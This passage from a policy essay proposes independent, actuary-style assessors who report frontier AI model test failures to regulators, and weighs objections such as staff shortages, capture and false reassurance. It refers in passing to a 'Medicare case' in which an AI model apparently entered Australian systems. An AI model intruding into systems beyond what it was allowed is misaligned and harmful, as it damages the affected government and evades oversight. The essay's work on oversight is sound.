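The assessor would have filed an unfavourable opinion with the regulator, recording which tests the model failed and by how much. If OpenAI later wanted to release the model or a successor, the assessor would have to explain what had changed, as British actuaries must when an estimate moves materially. Without that record, outsiders can't tell whether the company has fixed the problem or relaxed its standard.

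Shelving a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model internally. The assessor's opinion would cover internal use, so OpenAI would have needed a separate signature to let its staff run agents on GPT-6.1 Astra.

The duty could also do some harm, because managers who know that a bad test result goes to the regulator may order fewer tests or stop them early. New Zealand's actuaries have raised a similar worry about their own reporting duty. The law could set a minimum programme of tests, but that wouldn't protect the tests that curious researchers invent, which are often the most revealing.

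### Which regulator would receive the reports

The Medicare case shows why it matters who receives a report. OpenAI wrote to a public inbox for cybersecurity tips, where staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability after five days and marked its impact as low. Australia's AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office heard about it after nine days. An assessor's report to the same inbox would have faced the same delays.

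The United States has no federal regulator that supervises frontier developers the way the PRA supervises insurers. California's Office of Emergency Services receives risk summaries under SB 53, but its main job is preparing for disasters. The state's Attorney General can sue, usually after the harm is done. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, is the closest match to the PRA, but most of the companies it would need to visit are in California.

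California could create a small supervisory unit with technical staff and someone on duty at all hours. The unit would have to pass reports on quickly to any country whose systems an AI model had entered, because a report made only to California would not have helped the Australian government. If California didn't act, Australia could require developers to notify it directly. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome this.

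### Objections

There may not be enough qualified people. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI each had six people. Teams of that size at the 5 to 15 companies the EU's drafters had in mind would require 30 to 90 people, not counting reviewers. METR is already working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* says that the negotiators had discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, which would make any shortage worse. A regulator could begin with the three or four largest developers and let their teams share actuaries, though the quality of the first opinions would still vary.

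Capture is harder to prevent. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties. A regulator that chose the assessors and collected the fees could rule out this kind of conflict. It couldn't stop an assessor from hoping for a job at the developer in three years, and a long ban on such moves would shrink the already small pool of assessors.

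Developers also object that outsiders could leak trade secrets. On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to people who spoke to Reuters, although Anthropic's position seemed to soften within days. The actuarial model has an advantage here because the assessor reports in confidence to a regulator and doesn't depend on publishing the details. But Equitable's regulators also received information in private and failed to act on it, so the assessor should publish the type of opinion and the main reasons for it, under redaction rules like those METR has at Anthropic.

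The hardest objection to answer is that a signature may reassure people when it shouldn't. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure test results mean much outside the test settings. Anka Reuel of Stanford adds that evaluations are getting less accurate as AI systems become more complex. An honest assessor would often have to decline to give an opinion on the risk of catastrophe. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report shows that outside reviewers will publish unwelcome verdicts. Anthropic gave METR employee-level access five months later, so the criticism didn't end the relationship, though this is only one company.

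The law would still have to specify what happens when an assessor gives no opinion. If the developer then couldn't use or release the model, the assessor would face enormous pressure to sign, because billions of dollars would depend on one person's signature. If there were no consequences, the developer could ignore the assessor. A middle course would let the developer continue under tighter limits, for example with agents cut off from the internet, until the assessor could say more. On current evidence, most frontier models might spend a long time under those limits, and developers would lobby hard to loosen them.
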